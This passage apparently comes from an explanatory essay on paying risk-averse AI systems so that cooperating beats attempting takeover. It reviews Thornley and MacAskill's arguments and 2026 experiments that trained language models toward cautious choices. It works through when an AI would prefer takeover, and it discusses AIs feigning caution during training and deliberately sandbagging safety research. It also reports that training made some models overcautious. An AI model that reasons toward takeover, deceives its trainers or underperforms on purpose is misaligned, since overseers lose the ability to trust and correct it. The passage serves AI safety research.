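A real AI could only approximate a CARA function, and the approximation might be inconsistent enough to exploit. Thornley and MacAskill reply that any agent with limited computing power has this problem, so changing its preferences wouldn't remove it. This reply is weaker than the argument about exact CARA agents, because an AI that noticed it was cautious with small sums and reckless with large ones might want to make its preferences more consistent, and could do so by becoming risk-neutral throughout.

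### A ceiling without a floor

CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, and section 6 showed that an agent with such a utility function can end up caring mostly about remote chances of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that wants to create blue paperclips and prevent red ones. Its utility is a CARA function of the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones, with *α* at 0.01. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

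Such an AI may prefer to cooperate even when a takeover could prevent a disaster. Suppose the original choice also carries an independent 20% chance of a disaster, 2,000 red paperclips. A successful takeover would prevent this disaster, so attempting one leaves a 10% chance of it. Cooperating leaves the full 20%, but in 51% of those cases people will have paid the AI, and it can use the money to make 394 blue paperclips. That reduces the loss in utility by a factor of about 51. Cooperating is therefore as bad as a chance of just under 10% of the full loss: 9.8% from the cases where the AI isn't paid, plus 10.2% divided by about 51 from the cases where it is. The AI narrowly prefers to cooperate.

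This result depends on the AI being able to receive and spend its pay when the disaster happens. If the disaster would also destroy its bank account, the 394 blue paperclips no longer count and takeover becomes the better option.

The missing floor could also make an AI refuse an instruction that would greatly benefit people but slightly increase the chance of something terrible. Paying the AI helps here too, for the same reason. If the AI is at least 50% sure that it could use its pay in a disaster, it will follow instructions that roughly double the risk. To accept a thousandfold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal such as maximising human welfare, and think it fits better with following instructions within set limits.

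Cooperation may also be riskier than it looks for an AI that cares about every paperclip in the world, but making up for this risk takes very few extra paperclips. The AI's small purchases could change which people meet, which companies they found, and so how many paperclips humanity eventually makes. A successful takeover would remove this uncertainty, which risk-averse agents dislike. When takeover would bring only 1,000 paperclips, allowing for any amount of this uncertainty raises the number of paperclips the AI must be offered to cooperate from 392.95 to 393.18.

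### Paying an AI during training

A developer could offer an AI choices between gambles for real money, reward the choices that CARA favours, and let the AI spend its winnings after some safety vetting. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest a method that works alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the developer pays the AI so that each unit of reward raises the CARA utility of its total pay by the same amount.

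Suppose *α* is 0.01 and each unit of reward pays the AI enough money to raise its utility by 0.1. The first unit then pays $10.54 and the second $11.78. The ninth pays $69.31, because the AI's utility is by then close to its ceiling. With rewards set this way, learning to maximise average reward is the same as learning to maximise average utility from money. A task that can only succeed or fail has just two possible payments and gives the AI no risk to balance, but the developer could let the AI bet on its own success.

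The scheme makes the two aims coincide, so trainers can't tell from the AI's behaviour which one it has learned. An AI that cared only about reward and ignored the money would behave the same way throughout training. An AI that wanted takeover could also imitate caution until it saw a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is easier to instil than obedience, because an AI might learn it before it can deceive its trainers and because a rough version is enough. They can't show that it would last once the AI had a chance to take over the world, since nobody can safely offer that chance in training.

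### Whether caution carries over to enormous stakes

Two studies from 2026 test part of this question on language models. Thornley is a co-author of both.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, and told it that the dollar figures stood for equally vast resources. In each question, a "cooperate" option had the highest expected utility for a CARA agent with *α* = 0.01. A "rebel" option offered a smaller chance of a far larger prize and had the highest expected value in dollars.

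Before training, the model chose to cooperate in about 2% of the questions with astronomical stakes. The increase after training depended on the method:

- Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers raised the rate to around 70%.
- Replacing 300 of those questions with ones in which two or more options tied for best also gave around 70%.
- Training on 600 pairs of answers, each with a cautious answer marked as better than a risk-neutral one, gave 52%.
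- Activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs, gave 39%.

The team found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. They also trained a model to score other models' reasoning, and it rated cautious reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. Recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, so a model might not make choices as reliably.

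The increase from 2% to 70% is strong evidence that caution learned with small sums can affect choices about huge ones. But 70% is far from enough for safety, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. A model with a 30% chance of rebelling at each independent opportunity would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten. The questions also included the probabilities, whereas an AI considering a real takeover would have to estimate them.

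In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) taught caution without using gambles of this kind. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a short first-person description of a character with CARA preferences. The teacher was a copy of a model with the constitution in its instructions, and the student was a copy without it. The student responded to 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, and training moved its responses towards what the teacher would have written.

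They tested four models on questions from the earlier study. The table gives the average share of CARA-favoured choices at medium, high and astronomical stakes. Direct training means the first three methods in the list above.

| Model | Before training | Best student of 12 | Its teacher | Best of three direct methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 65.6% |
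| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.6% |

All four models could act as the cautious character when instructed to, but only the Gemma models learned to do so without the instructions. The wording of the constitution also mattered. Without worked examples or a description of the utility curve, Gemma-4-31B cooperated in 90.5% of the astronomical questions when the constitution stated the traits directly ("I am risk-averse"), and in 54.5% when it gave the same traits as procedures to follow.

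Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding the decision in a longer piece of work or replacing the probabilities with words such as "likely". On these versions, the best students of both Qwen models scored 90% and 95%, while the directly trained models scored 46–57%. For the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. A method's score on the standard questions was therefore a poor guide to how it did when the decision looked different, and a real opportunity for takeover would look very different from any of these tests.

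Some of the models became too cautious. In one set of questions, only an excessively risk-averse agent would choose a small but likely sum over a good gamble. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in 82% of these before training, but its best student did so in only 61.5%.

All four models also came to prefer smaller rewards now over larger ones later more often. Impatience could make a slow takeover less attractive, as heavy discounting did in section 5. It would also make an AI less interested in promises of later payment.

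### Doing useful work

Research and business often reward risk-taking, so a very cautious AI might be a poor worker. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI only has to be cautious about its own resources. Hedge funds similarly employ traders who are careful with their own savings, and design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money.

An employer could do the same by paying an AI in chances of a fixed bonus. Suppose each $1,000 of profit adds one percentage point to the AI's chance of receiving $50. A project with a sure profit of $20,000 gives the AI a 20% chance of the bonus. A project with a 50% chance of making $50,000 gives it a 25% chance overall, so even a highly risk-averse AI will choose the second project.

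The scheme works for an agent that separates its own money from its employer's, and the evidence on whether language models do this is mixed. In one test by Dhoot and colleagues, models chose between gambles with a user's money. Training raised Gemma-4-12B's share of CARA-favoured choices from 23% to between 35% and 57%, depending on the constitution, even though every constitution told the model to follow the user's own attitude to risk. Gemma-4-31B's share hardly changed.

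Training can also make models more cautious unintentionally. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The effect persisted across different prompts and influenced the models' economic forecasts.

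Payment could even improve a misaligned AI's work. Such an AI may deliberately do poorly at tasks that would make a takeover harder, such as safety research. If a task would lower its chance of takeover from 50% to 49%, a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe to do it properly, but the CARA agent with *α* at 0.01 would want $1.99. Paying for good work is easiest when people can check the result. If they can't judge the work for five years, they can promise to pay for it then, and the $394 from the first example becomes $633.

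### Losing the warning of a failed takeover

A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of success. It would probably fail, and the failure would show everyone that the danger was real. A risk-averse AI would take the payment instead and might not attempt a takeover until it was almost sure to succeed. Training AIs to be risk-averse could therefore prevent the small disasters that would have led people to prepare for a large one.

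But relying on failed takeovers for warnings is dangerous. If ten AIs each make an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Thornley and MacAskill propose instead to offer an AI money to reveal its goals and, subject to vetting, let it spend the money as it liked. Researchers could then study its purchases as evidence of what it wanted. Those purchases might still alarm politicians and the public less than an attempted takeover would.

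### Making the payment credible

An AI has reason to doubt any promise of payment, because its developers control nearly everything it sees and often make fake offers to test it. It might also doubt that anyone will honour old promises after AI has transformed society. Thornley and MacAskill think that the first step is to actually pay AIs, and that the sums are small enough for a company to build a long record of payment. Companies could also reserve a communication channel for real offers, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. Salib and Goldstein go furthest, recommending that AIs have property and contract rights.

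The AI doesn't have to trust people much to accept a deal if takeover is unlikely. With a 5% chance of takeover, it will accept about $179 if it thinks there is a 6% chance that it will be paid. But if it thinks payment is no more likely than takeover, it will refuse any offer, even a billion dollars.

The same is true of offers from outsiders who want the AI to work for them. If its developers offer a 51% chance of $394, an outsider whom the AI trusts only 50% can't win it over even by offering the whole universe. An outsider whom it trusts 60% can win it over with $200, and the developers couldn't win it back by offering more money.
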